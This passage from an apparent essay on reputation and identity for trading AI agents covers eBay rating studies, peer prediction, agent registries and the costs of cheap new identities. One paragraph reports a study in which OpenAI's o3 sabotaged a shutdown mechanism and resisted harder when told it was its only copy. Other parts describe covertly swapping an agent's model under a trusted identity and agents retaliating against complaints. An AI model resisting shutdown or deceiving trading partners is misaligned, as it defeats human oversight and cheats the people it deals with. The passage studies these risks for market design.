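On eBay, each trader could see the other's rating before leaving one in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 trades from seven countries. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time otherwise. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so within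 about 18 hours.

A negative rating could hurt a buyer because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay added up the ratings from both roles. Many unhappy buyers therefore seem to have left no rating or waited for the seller to rate first. Retaliation appeared in less than 1.2% of the trades in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it affected many more. About four in five rated users had more than 99% positive ratings.

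For a time eBay also let two traders withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement. This gave sellers another reason to retaliate with an undeserved negative rating, because the buyer might then agree to withdraw both. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) tested such an option in laboratory markets and found that it made conflicts worse and reduced both trust and trustworthiness.

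The 2012 study compared two fixes in an experiment with 192 students. The first hid both ratings until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. The second kept the open ratings but added a more detailed rating that only buyers could give and sellers could not answer. The students traded for 60 rounds. In each round, a seller auctioned a good to three possible buyers, received the price and then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%.

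| | Open ratings | Hidden until both have rated | Open, plus buyer-only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gains from trade, compared with open ratings | – | 16% higher (may be chance) | 27% higher |

Hiding the ratings made them more informative but less common. Traders had often given a positive rating to get one back, and these ratings had at least recorded successful deals. When RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched to hidden ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings. In the laboratory, quality collapsed towards the end under all three rules, as one would expect when everyone knows which round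 is last.

eBay, which the researchers were advising, introduced the buyer-only rating in 2007. Buyers answered four questions about the sale on a five-point scale, and sellers saw only their averages. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed ratings but a positive open one, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time. After a negative open rating with equally low detailed ones, the figure was 47%. Bolton and colleagues also report that sellers with good detailed scores became more likely to sell their goods and sellers with poor ones less likely. eBay asked them to keep those data confidential, so outsiders cannot check this last result.

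### Silence

Buyers who have had a bad experience are less likely to leave a rating. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites work by Nosko and Tadelis for this finding and notes that it makes buyers' average experience hard to estimate from ratings. Dellarocas and Wood (2008) tried to infer buyers' satisfaction from missing ratings on eBay. Under some additional assumptions, they estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings suggested.

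A platform can correct for some of this because it knows how many sales each seller made. Suppose seven in ten satisfied buyers leave a rating, but only one in ten dissatisfied buyers does. Two sellers make 100 sales each, and the first satisfies 90 buyers while the second satisfies 70.

| | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Positive share of ratings | Positive share of all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
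| First seller | 63 | 1 | 98% | 63% |
| Second seller | 49 | 3 | 94% | 49% |

Dividing by all sales widens the gap from 4 points to 14. The correction assumes that both sellers' customers are equally likely to leave ratings. If the first seller dealt mainly with firms that never rate anyone, it would look worse than it is. The correction also needs a reliable count of sales, which a platform has if it handles the payments, but a bare registry of agents might not have one.

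### Inflated ratings

Ratings can become uninformative even when raters don't fear retaliation, because many people dislike harming a stranger's business over a small fault. Managers who rate their own staff show the same leniency. Once nearly everyone has top marks, a slightly lower mark does real damage, so raters hesitate to give it. On ride-hailing services, both passengers and drivers treat anything below five stars as a bad rating.

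In the eBay data, about 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed ratings still gave a positive open rating. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged two out of five, the share was 30%. Some of these buyers probably feared the seller's reply, and others may have been polite.

Most sellers had 100% positive open ratings, but very few averaged five out of five on the detailed questions. Besides the secrecy, the finer scale seems to have helped. When Bolton and colleagues reduced the five-point laboratory ratings to three points, the original ratings still carried extra information about the quality that sellers would deliver. A platform could also show a seller's rank among comparable sellers. If the average seller has 4.8 out of five, a buyer learns more from hearing that a seller is in the bottom tenth than from seeing a score of 4.6.

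### Bought and invented ratings

A seller can also pay people to post praise, or post it through buyer accounts it controls. In the second postcard experiment, the researchers opened fictitious buyer accounts, bought from themselves and posted complaints about nonexistent faults, but they could have posted praise just as easily.

eBay had already made this harder than it once was. Until about 2000, any user could rate any other, but after that a rating required a completed sale. This raises the cost of a false rating by less than it seems, because a seller who buys from itself gets its own money back. If a platform charged 5% commission, fifty invented sales of a $15 lot would cost the seller only $37.50. Giving more weight to expensive sales would raise the price of a false record in proportion.

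Platforms can also consider who is rating. eBay's score counted each user only once, and from 2005 it disregarded ratings from users who left the site soon afterwards. In China, ratings from buyers who had not proved their identity did not count towards a seller's reputation. Suspicious patterns can also reveal false ratings. In the postcard experiment, two complaints about one seller came from accounts with no history and appeared within a minute of each other. The researchers later called this their own mistake.

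### Paying for honest reports

Paying buyers for every rating would lead more of them to leave one, but it would reward careless or false ratings as well as true ones. More ratings also don't necessarily improve a market. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, a Platform Papers article based on a field experiment by Fradkin and Holtz on Airbnb, argues that platforms should consider how many transactions take place and how well buyers and sellers are matched.

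A platform can instead make the payment depend on what another buyer reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed such a scheme in 2005, now usually called peer prediction. It relies on one buyer's experience with a seller helping to predict the next buyer's.

Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and deliver a good lot 90% of the time, while the other half do so 30% of the time. Two buyers, Ana and Ben, each buy from the same seller.

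- If Ana's lot is good, the seller is probably reliable, and the chance that Ben's lot is good too is 75%.
- If Ana's lot is bad, the chance that Ben's is good falls to 37.5%.

The platform treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. If she reports "good", her forecast is a 0.75 probability that Ben reports "good", and if she reports "bad", it is 0.375. The platform pays her 1 minus the square of her error, counting a "good" report from Ben as 1 and a "bad" one as 0. For example, if both report "good", she earns 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94. The table shows what she can expect to earn if Ben is honest.

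| | Ana reports "good" | Ana reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's lot was good | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Ana's lot was bad | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Honesty earns Ana about 0.14 more in either case, so the platform would have to multiply all the payments by a little over seven to outweigh a $1 bribe for a false report. The scheme also gives her a reason to inspect the lot. She would expect 0.74 if she reported "good" without looking, compared with 0.79 if she inspected it and reported honestly. At this scale, she will inspect only if doing so costs her less than about 0.06.

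The platform has to know roughly how common reliable sellers are and how often they deliver, or it will set the wrong payments. A worse problem is that honesty is only one of the equilibria. If Ben always reports "good", Ana does best by also always reporting "good", and each then earns 0.94, more than either could expect from honesty. Two accounts with the same owner could easily arrange this. Bolton and colleagues add that the scheme does not deal with retaliation, so a platform would still have to hide the ratings or make them one-sided.

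### What changes when the traders are AI agents

Software could remove some of these failures, because many of them come from the effort it takes people to leave and read ratings. An AI agent can file a report after every deal and read all of a seller's ratings before buying. Such an agent would have helped the postcard buyers who never clicked through to the complaints.

Reading everything helps only if the agent weighs it sensibly. Perrault and Wilder found that reframing a task can dramatically change an agent's behaviour. This gives some reason to doubt that agents will weigh what they read sensibly, since a seller can put persuasive text in its listings and replies to complaints. Routine reports may also come too early. The first manufacturer's agent can confirm tonight that a box of connectors arrived, but the firm may not discover until three weeks later, on the assembly line, that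 a tenth are faulty.

Agents may also repeat failures that have little to do with human laziness. An agent that serves its principal may retaliate against complaints if doing so discourages them, and it may withhold a good supplier's record if reporting it would help a competitor. Hiding ratings until both sides have rated should reduce retaliation among agents as it does among people, although agents that trade with each other thousands of times a day might still guess who complained. Peer prediction could become harder because copies of the same model might all settle on reporting "good" without communicating, and they might make the same mistakes when they inspect a delivery.

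The eBay results also come from a market where ratings were never the only protection. eBay pursued fraud, had a procedure for resolving disputes, and could remove a rating if the buyer had not paid. Other platforms promise buyers their money back. *Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered some buyers a guarantee on selected sellers. The guarantee strongly steered those buyers towards those sellers.

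Such protections make it hard to apply the 8% premium to a market of AI agents. Where a platform refunds buyers and excludes the worst sellers, ratings only have to address the remaining risk, and a modest premium may be enough. In an open registry that holds no payments and can't expel anyone, ratings would also have to deter outright theft, and the postcard experiment gives no evidence that they could.

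## What counts as the same agent, and how an identifier is tied to someone responsible

An eBay rating belonged to an account, and most accounts had a single owner, a person or business that would probably still own the account a month later. Agent 4471's trading partners can't assume the same. The second manufacturer may run forty copies of the agent today, switch it to a different model tomorrow and sell it to another firm next week, all under the same label. The third premise requires a record to attach to an identity that its holder cannot easily drop or multiply, so a registry first has to decide what the label refers to.

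### What the label could stand for

Suppose 4471 accepts the chips and never sends the connectors. A complaint could count against the model, which is the trained weights that many firms rent, or against the deployment, which is that model together with the instructions, tools and memory the manufacturer has given it. It could also count against the single instance that made the deal, the account it logged in through, or the manufacturer.

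The five candidates differ in how well they help later partners predict conduct, and in whom they deter.

| The record attaches to | What a good record predicts | Who loses if it turns bad |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Habits common to all copies, but little about one user's instructions | The developer, and every honest firm that rents the model |
| Deployment | The conduct of all copies with this setup, until someone changes it | Whoever runs it, unless a new setup is cheap |
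| Instance | The conduct of this copy while it runs | Nobody, once it has shut down |
| Account | The conduct of whoever holds the login | The holder, until it sells or abandons the account |
| Principal | How this firm chooses, instructs and supervises its agents | The firm |

A record kept only for the model would hardly deter the second manufacturer. Suppose 10,000 firms rent the model, and one more fraud costs them a total of 100 in lost trade. The cheating firm gains 1, and its share of the loss is about 0.01. The developer cares about the model's reputation and may train it better in response, but the developer can't see or control what each customer tells its agents to do.

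A registry can cover several levels at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance its own identifier and letting that ID link to information about larger groups. A list of past incidents could cover this instance, this user, this version of the system or all its versions. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to one Boeing 747's maintenance history and can also lead to facts about all 747s. A buyer could then see that 4471 is new, that its owner has 300 clean deals, and that the model it runs on has a known weakness.

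### A thousand copies at once

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, points out that the same configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Suppose the manufacturer runs 1,000 copies of 4471, each copy makes five deals, and a flaw in their shared instructions makes them fail to deliver in 2% of deals. If each copy has its own record, about 90% of the records will show no failures (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). A pooled record would show about 100 failures in 5,000 deals. When copies have the same setup and the same owner, a pooled record therefore predicts their behavior better than separate records do.

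Whether pooling also deters depends on what the copies want. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so a judge has to tell the two apart. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly give Betty her money and then confess to Betty's offences, so only punishing both will work. Copies that all pursue the manufacturer's profit resemble this second pair. If each copy has its own record, one can cheat while the others' records stay clean.

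There is a little evidence on whether AI systems care what happens to their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the models may have been responding to a more dramatic prompt, and the experiment did not involve trade or reputation. A market designer would be unwise to rely on one instance caring what happens to the next.

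The manufacturer is a safer target, because it owns the profits of every copy. Arbel and colleagues call connecting each AI action to a human principal "thin" identification. They consider it necessary but insufficient, because owners often can't foresee or watch what their agents do. If the law held only Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murderous rampage, the employee, who is best able to prevent it, would have no legal reason to. "Thick" identification would sort AI systems into separate agents with stable, coherent goals, so that penalties could reach the agents too. They grant that nobody knows how to tell such agents apart by inspection, since a swarm may mix models from several companies, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends.

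To get around this problem, they propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. The law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share that certificate only with others that had the same goals, since they could lose the company's money and computing power by sharing it with the wrong ones. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt. Outsiders could then keep a record for the company without counting the AI copies inside it.

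This would work only if the AI systems running the company cared about its resources over a long period, which is close to what one would want to prove. Bankruptcy is also slow, so a badly run A-corp could cheat many customers before it went bankrupt. But even if the incentives inside the company failed, an A-corp would have an identifiable human owner.

### When the model changes overnight

Suppose 4471 has a record of 200 good deals when the manufacturer replaces its model. That record is now partly about a different machine. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes whenever the underlying model does. A fine-tuned system (one trained further for a particular use) also gets a new system identifier, with a link to the old one.

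The link does not settle how much of the old record should count. If changing the model erases the record, firms will put off useful upgrades, including security fixes. If the record carries over in full, an owner can earn a good reputation with a careful model, then switch to a dishonest one that keeps that reputation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes this attack on two earlier identity schemes. The attacker registers a valid identifier, earns a high reputation and secretly swaps the model while the agent is running.

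A partial discount is more sensible than either extreme. In the market from the peer-prediction example, half the agents deliver a good lot 90% of the time and half do so 30% of the time, so a random newcomer does so 60% of the time on average. Suppose the old record shows that 4471 was one of the reliable agents. If nine in ten replacements leave an agent's conduct unchanged and the tenth makes it like a random newcomer's, the new 4471 should deliver a good lot 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, or 87% of the time. If only half of replacements leave conduct unchanged, the figure drops to 75%.

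*Tempting the Agent* offers a convenient way to record this, because its model separates the level of a reputation from its maturity (the amount of evidence behind it), and both attract business. After a replacement, a registry could keep 4471's score unchanged but reduce the number of deals that count towards it.

All this assumes that someone notices the change. *AI Identity* notes that model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, give no cryptographic guarantee that the model now running is the one described. They can also become outdated without anyone meaning to deceive. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

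An issuer can vouch for a digital fingerprint of the model's files, but an attacker who gains control of the issuer can make it vouch for a substitute model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* therefore also proposes a behavioural fingerprint, which compares what the agent does with how the declared model should behave. This might catch a crude swap, but new instructions can also change an agent's behaviour, so the test could raise false alarms when the model has not changed.

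Attaching the record to the manufacturer solves part of the problem. When the manufacturer replaces a model, the record becomes a weaker guide to how well the new one will perform, but it remains as strong a deterrent as before because complaints about the new model will count against the firm that chose it.

### Forks, mergers and very short lives

Owners can also split an agent in two. Suppose 4471 has 300 good deals and the manufacturer copies it, including its memory, into two agents that then operate separately. If each inherits the full record, the manufacturer can ruin one agent's reputation and still have the other's. If neither inherits it, an honest firm loses its history whenever it expands this way.

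*IDs for AI Systems* contains tentative rules for cases like this:

- An instance that someone saves and later reloads keeps its old ID, because its past incidents still help to explain its behaviour.
- Two branches of one conversation get separate IDs, each with a link to their common ancestor.
- A composite built from several instances gets a new ID with links to its parts, since the parts may go on running by themselves.

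With such links, a later partner could count the 300 deals once, as the shared past of both branches, and treat a fraud by one branch as a warning about the other. Chan and colleagues don't work out how to score a family of agents, and acknowledge that users can evade the links. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session by hand, or build a system at home that combines the outputs of two rented instances. The company renting out the instances would see only two ordinary customer sessions.

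Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, want an identity protocol that tracks an agent's genealogy and works for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. The shortest-lived agents have no future business to lose, so their record has to belong to something that lasts longer.

*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) models sellers who are active for only two periods but can sell their business names to newcomers. Only the names have track records, so a name's reputation can outlast any one seller. A deployment could similarly hold a reputation across many short-lived AI instances. The manufacturer would own the deployment's name throughout, so unlike any single instance, it would have an owner's reason to protect that name.

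### When a good name is for sale

Someone can sell an agent just by handing over a password and a secret key. The agent's identifier, record and network traffic may look the same afterwards, even if the new owner has entirely different plans.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. He shows that people will always trade names, and that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. A good name may be worth more to a bad firm, which can't build a good reputation by itself, than to a good firm, which can and would only save time by buying one.

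Suppose a good name brings in $1 a week more than an unknown one, and a reliable newcomer needs ten weeks to earn one. The newcomer should pay at most about $10 to buy one instead. An unreliable agent could never earn a good name, but if complaints take 15 weeks to ruin it, the name is worth $15 to that agent, which would outbid the newcomer. If complaints ruined the name in five weeks, the newcomer would outbid the unreliable agent. How quickly a record reflects bad news therefore affects who buys it. On eBay, a single complaint hardly counted against an established name, so a dishonest trader who bought one would have been able to use it for quite a while.

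Letting customers see when a name is sold helps, but it doesn't end the trade in names. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) models a market in which customers know that a respected name has a new owner, and in equilibrium they continue to trust it. Competent firms in the model can also set themselves apart from incompetent ones by buying names, which they can't do when sales are hidden. A registry therefore has good reason to publish changes of ownership, even if nobody resets the record in response.

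Letting sellers sell their names looks doubtful as a way to stop them from cheating just before they leave a market. The argument for it is that a seller who can sell a clean record has a reason to protect it until the last day. Filipovich (2000) examined this idea in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse. Nobody has yet shown which of these models best describes a market for agents.

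A ban on selling IDs would be difficult to enforce. Owners could lend their IDs instead, although Chan and colleagues expect some to hesitate because a borrower could damage the ID's reputation. If a company owns the ID, a buyer can acquire the whole company. Unlike copying a key, such a sale leaves evidence in company registers and contracts.

### One purchase, step by step

These cases favour a record that identifies both the deployment and the firm behind it. Designers mostly connect the two with digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Only the holder of the private key can make one.

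Suppose the second manufacturer wants 4471 to buy $14,000 of memory chips from the first firm. A typical design would work roughly like this.

1. The manufacturer proves to a registry which company it is, for instance with its company registration.
2. Its software generates a pair of keys. The registry issues the identifier 4471 and lists the public key beside it.
3. The manufacturer signs a credential for 4471. Whoever holds this key may order electronic components and their delivery on the manufacturer's behalf, for up to $20,000 an order, until 30 November. The registry signs another, confirming that a company it has checked is behind 4471.
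4. When 4471 approaches the first firm's agent, that agent sends it a random number. 4471 signs the number with its private key and returns it. A thief who had recorded an earlier exchange could not reuse it, because the number is new each time.
5. The selling agent checks the signatures on both credentials and confirms that they refer to the key that has just signed. It also checks the date, the type of goods and the amount, and asks the registry whether anyone has revoked either credential.
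6. 4471 signs the order. The seller keeps it with the credentials, as evidence of what the manufacturer had authorised.
7. 4471 starts a subagent to book the courier and signs a narrower credential for it, good for one delivery costing up to $300. The courier company can follow the signatures from the subagent to 4471 and from 4471 to the manufacturer.
8. Two days later, the manufacturer discovers that someone has stolen the private key. It revokes the credential, and the next seller that checks will refuse the order.

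In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list three attacks that such a system has to withstand. Someone might alter the ID on its way to the seller, but the encryption browsers already use would prevent this. Someone might also invent an ID and claim that a trusted issuer wrote it, but it would lack the issuer's signature. Finally, an impostor might attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The challenge in step 4 guards against this, as long as the impostor doesn't have the key.

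Revoking a credential protects only sellers that check whether it is still valid. A seller relying on yesterday's revocation list would still ship to the thief, and revocation doesn't cancel orders the thief has already placed. Some statements in a credential also go out of date. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) gives the example of claims about how an agent will behave, which become less reliable the longer it operates.

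The checks show only that 4471 holds a certain key and that a real company has authorised the holder to spend $14,000 on chips. They don't show that the company will pay, or that the agent runs on the same model as last week. If the manufacturer gives the same key to 1,000 copies of the agent, they will all look like 4471 to the seller.

### Who vouches for what

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes identity binding, certification and the agent ID. Identity binding covers steps 1 and 2. Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about the agent. These claims could cover what it may buy, which tools it can use, how closely humans supervise it and whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The agent ID contains the identifier, the bound identity and the certificates.

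OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, already lets a service tie an agent's requests to a user account. But an OAuth token belongs to one service, so the first firm can't use it to learn that the agent now offering connectors cheated somebody elsewhere last week. The token also doesn't link a subagent to the agent that created it.

An agent's identifier may be tied to more than one party. An employee may run the agent, a manager may review its actions, and an insurer may have agreed to cover its mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that current systems offer little way to authenticate anyone but the user. The choice of party matters for reputation because a record attached to the employee no longer affects the firm's incentives once that employee leaves.

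A certificate is reliable only if its issuer checks the holders properly. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, sold privacy certificates to websites, often without performing any of the checks it claimed to make. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman presented evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Careless certification had apparently attracted the sites that most needed help to look trustworthy. Issuers of agent credentials would also be tempted to skip checks, since the firms they are supposed to check are their customers.

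Another gap is agents that people run on their own machines, which have no hosting company to issue an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* points to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated the issuing of certificates websites use to prove their identity, as a possible model. The paper suggests that services could experiment with requiring IDs for large payments or for contacting humans, while still admitting agents without them, perhaps at a slower rate.

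### A responsible party without a name on every deal

The second manufacturer may not want every supplier to know what it is buying. Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be bound to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to someone with a right to it, much as internet providers can disclose a customer's details in a criminal investigation.

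Hadfield and colleagues describe a more detailed version, which came out of a workshop of 25 researchers, company staff and regulators in August 2026. It centres on the pairwise pseudonymous identifier. The manufacturer registers agent 4471 with a third-party registry and receives an identifier that, like a number plate, means little by itself. If the agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can ask the registry to trace the identifier to a legal person.

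The identifier is linked to an agent profile, which the owner files in advance. The profile would normally contain the agent's underlying models and evaluations, the identity of its principal, what the agent may do and who approved it, and any other details that a particular trade needs. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and disclose them only through a legal process, if the agent had caused harm.

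Suppliers would decide how much to check. For a $20 order, a supplier might ignore identity or confirm only that an identifier exists. For $14,000 it might also ask for proof of authorisation, and for a much larger sum it might refuse to trade until it knew the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues think this could start with existing protocols, without new laws or a new public body.

Pairwise pseudonyms make it harder for an agent's reputation to spread. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, so that services can't link their records. Suppose one supplier knows the manufacturer's agent as 8C1 and another knows it as F07. If the first supplier complains about 8C1, the second can't connect the complaint to F07, so the pseudonyms hide the manufacturer's bad conduct as well as its business secrets.

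The registry could solve this by collecting complaints made under all of a principal's pseudonyms and disclosing only limited information, such as whether any complaints are unresolved. But it would then be the only party able to assemble a record, so it could take bribes or extort payments, like the judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues. The profile's standard items don't include past conduct, so the current proposal would help identify the responsible party after a fraud but wouldn't create a reputation that warns the next supplier.

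### Where the standards stand

Most of the standards work is at an early stage, and the schemes identify different things. Much of the work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting between the groups responsible for OAuth and for WIMSE, a project on identifying running software across different systems. Participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, a distinction the standard's users have not always made. A separate exploratory session, called AUDIT, covered tracing delegation and interactions among agents.

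Flanagan also cautions against treating every question about an agent as a question of identity. Knowing which software made a request does little to help a service decide whether to grant it, and the service can often confirm that an agent is authorized without knowing who authorized it.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is a draft submitted to the IETF, which accepts drafts from anyone. It proposes a hierarchy like that of internet domain names, in which one authority would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases and competing registrars would enrol agents. In the highest of its five tiers, an identity depends on a security chip whose key nobody can extract or copy, and each chip supports at most one identity, so it is expensive for one owner to operate many identities. Agents without such hardware can enrol in the lowest tier and earn trust over time.

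The chip identifies a machine, so its owner could still replace the model or run many copies behind it. Drake defines identities as permanent and non-transferable, but the chip cannot prevent someone from selling the computer that contains it. The design also allows but does not require human operators, so an agent could have a unique and lasting identity with nobody answerable for it. This would satisfy the third premise but not the fifth.

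The Agent Name Service, which Ken Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also borrows from domain names. It gives an agent a readable name that includes its provider, capability and version, and uses certificates to show that the name is genuine. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. The paper invites comments on a possible project and sets no requirements.

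Some governments are considering a legal identity instead. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would recognise companies owned by humans and run by agents, and Congress was considering it in August 2026. Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced a similar proposal, for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", in July. They doubt that legal personhood is necessary for accountability, since existing liability and company law already apply to the people behind an agent. They also warn that owners might use such companies to shift liability away from themselves.

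| Scheme | What it identifies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | A software client with access to one service | In wide use; its fit for agents is under discussion |
| WIMSE | Running software across several systems | IETF working group |
| AUDIT | Chains of delegation among agents | Exploratory IETF session |
| Drake's registry | A hardware chip or, in the lowest tier, a software key | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 16 October 2026 |
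| Agent Name Service | A named agent, with its provider and version | Proposal |
| NIST concept paper | Agents and their authority within existing standards | Consultation document |
| Pairwise pseudonyms | An agent and, through a registry, its principal | Workshop proposal |
| Argentina and Delaware | A company that agents run | Legislative proposals in mid-2026 |

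## Why cheap new identities weaken reputation

Most of these schemes would let a supplier confirm that it is dealing with agent 4471, but few would stop the manufacturer from registering more agents. If registration is free, the manufacturer can misuse it in two ways.

A party that can easily create new identities can whitewash, or drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, as when 4471 comes back as 4472. It can also mount a Sybil attack by operating many identities that appear independent, such as fifty invented customers who praise 4471. Invented parties can also manipulate prices, as five of them might by bidding against the first firm's agent to push up the price of connectors.

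A defence against one of these problems may not work against the other. For example, eBay's rule that only buyers can leave ratings makes false praise more expensive, but it doesn't stop a seller from coming back under a new name. Similarly, a lifelong ban on 4471 would not remove the fifty customers.

### Newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation survives when anyone can take a new name at will. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round and play the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those of the swap, each reduced by 1. If both players swap honestly, each gains 1. If one cheats, it gains 2 and its victim loses 1. If both keep their lots, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of newcomers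 arrive. Everyone can look up every identifier's history, but a player can take a new identifier before any round, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

Milgrom and colleagues studied a rule in which a cheat's next partner punishes it. With permanent identifiers, much the same rule can keep players honest as long as α is at most 1/2. When identifiers are free, the rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will ship to it again.

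If all players stopped shipping as soon as anyone cheated, a cheater would gain nothing from a new name, but one mistake would end all trade, as in Kandori's example. Stopping for only a few rounds doesn't solve this in a large market, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

Making a new name worth less than an old one does discourage cheats from changing names. Under the strategy that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", veterans with good records ship goods to one another. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer ships its goods, but the veteran sometimes keeps its own. The newcomer accepts this because it will be a veteran from the next round on. A cheat that changes its name becomes a newcomer again and has to pay the same dues.

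To deter cheating, the dues have to outweigh the 1 that an agent gains by cheating. An agent that returns as a newcomer loses 2 if its next partner is a veteran that collects dues, ending up with −1 instead of 1. If its next partner is another newcomer, it loses 1, because it can no longer collect dues itself. Since a fraction α of partners are newcomers, the average loss is 2 − α. The agent suffers this loss only if it is still in the market, which has probability 1 − α. In a large market where mistakes are rare, veterans must therefore collect dues with probability at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). If one player in ten leaves each round, that is about 58%.

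Each time a veteran collects dues from a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1, so the market loses 1. These losses add up to a share α/(2 − α) of the possible gains from trade, which is about 5% if one player in ten leaves each round and 11% if one in five does. A supplier that stays for years loses little, because the dues cost it, in total, an average of about half the profit on one honest deal. If agents stay for an average of only four deals, they lose a seventh of what they could have earned.

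Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large market with occasional mistakes, provided that α is below 0.3. Their proof relies on veterans having to earn enough more than newcomers, on average, that nobody gains by cheating and starting again with a new identity. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to cheat newcomers, because this moves income from newcomers to veterans, while other punishments only destroy it. By this measure, the common practice of starting newcomers on small deals wastes more than the dues do.

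In real markets, the dues newcomers face are often milder. In online trading of cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send his cards first. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship to a veteran immediately.

### How long the wait has to be

Dues can also be a wait for business. For example, an agent that earns 10 a round and has a discount factor of 0.9 would gain an extra 30 by cheating once, but it would then need a new identity, which would get no business for N rounds. The agent would lose earnings with a present value of 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^N), or 90(1 − 0.9^N). This is 24.4 for three rounds and 31.0 for four, so the wait must last at least four rounds to deter cheating. If cheating brought in more than an extra 90, no wait would be long enough, because all the agent's later business is worth only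 90.

A fee for each new identity shortens the wait. If the agent has to pay when it registers again, the fee only needs to cover the difference between 30 and the lost earnings.

| Rounds without business | Earnings lost | Fee needed to deter a cheat worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 0 |

Honest newcomers lose about the same amount in every row, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. But a fee at least goes to someone, such as the registry's operator, while nobody gains from a round without business.

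An owner of software agents can also get around a waiting period by registering spare identities early. The example assumes that the agent earns nothing while its new identity waits, but the owner can register 4472 today and leave it idle while 4471 keeps earning. When 4471 cheats four rounds later, 4472 has already completed its wait, and the owner has lost no earnings. The players in Friedman and Resnick's model can't do this, because each of them uses one identifier at a time. A registry of AI agents should therefore not treat an identity's age alone as a sign of good conduct. Dues deter an owner with spare identities only if the owner has to pay them separately for each identity, through a fee or real trades on poor terms.

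### A free name that its holder can't replace

A fee for new identities burdens some traders more than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and each earns about 10 from honest trade. Rich players mind a payment only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Since cheating gains 1, a fee must exceed 100 to deter the rich, but no poor player would pay 100 to earn 10. Dividing the fees among the players would return the money on average, but players who left early would still lose, and others might stay just to collect a share.

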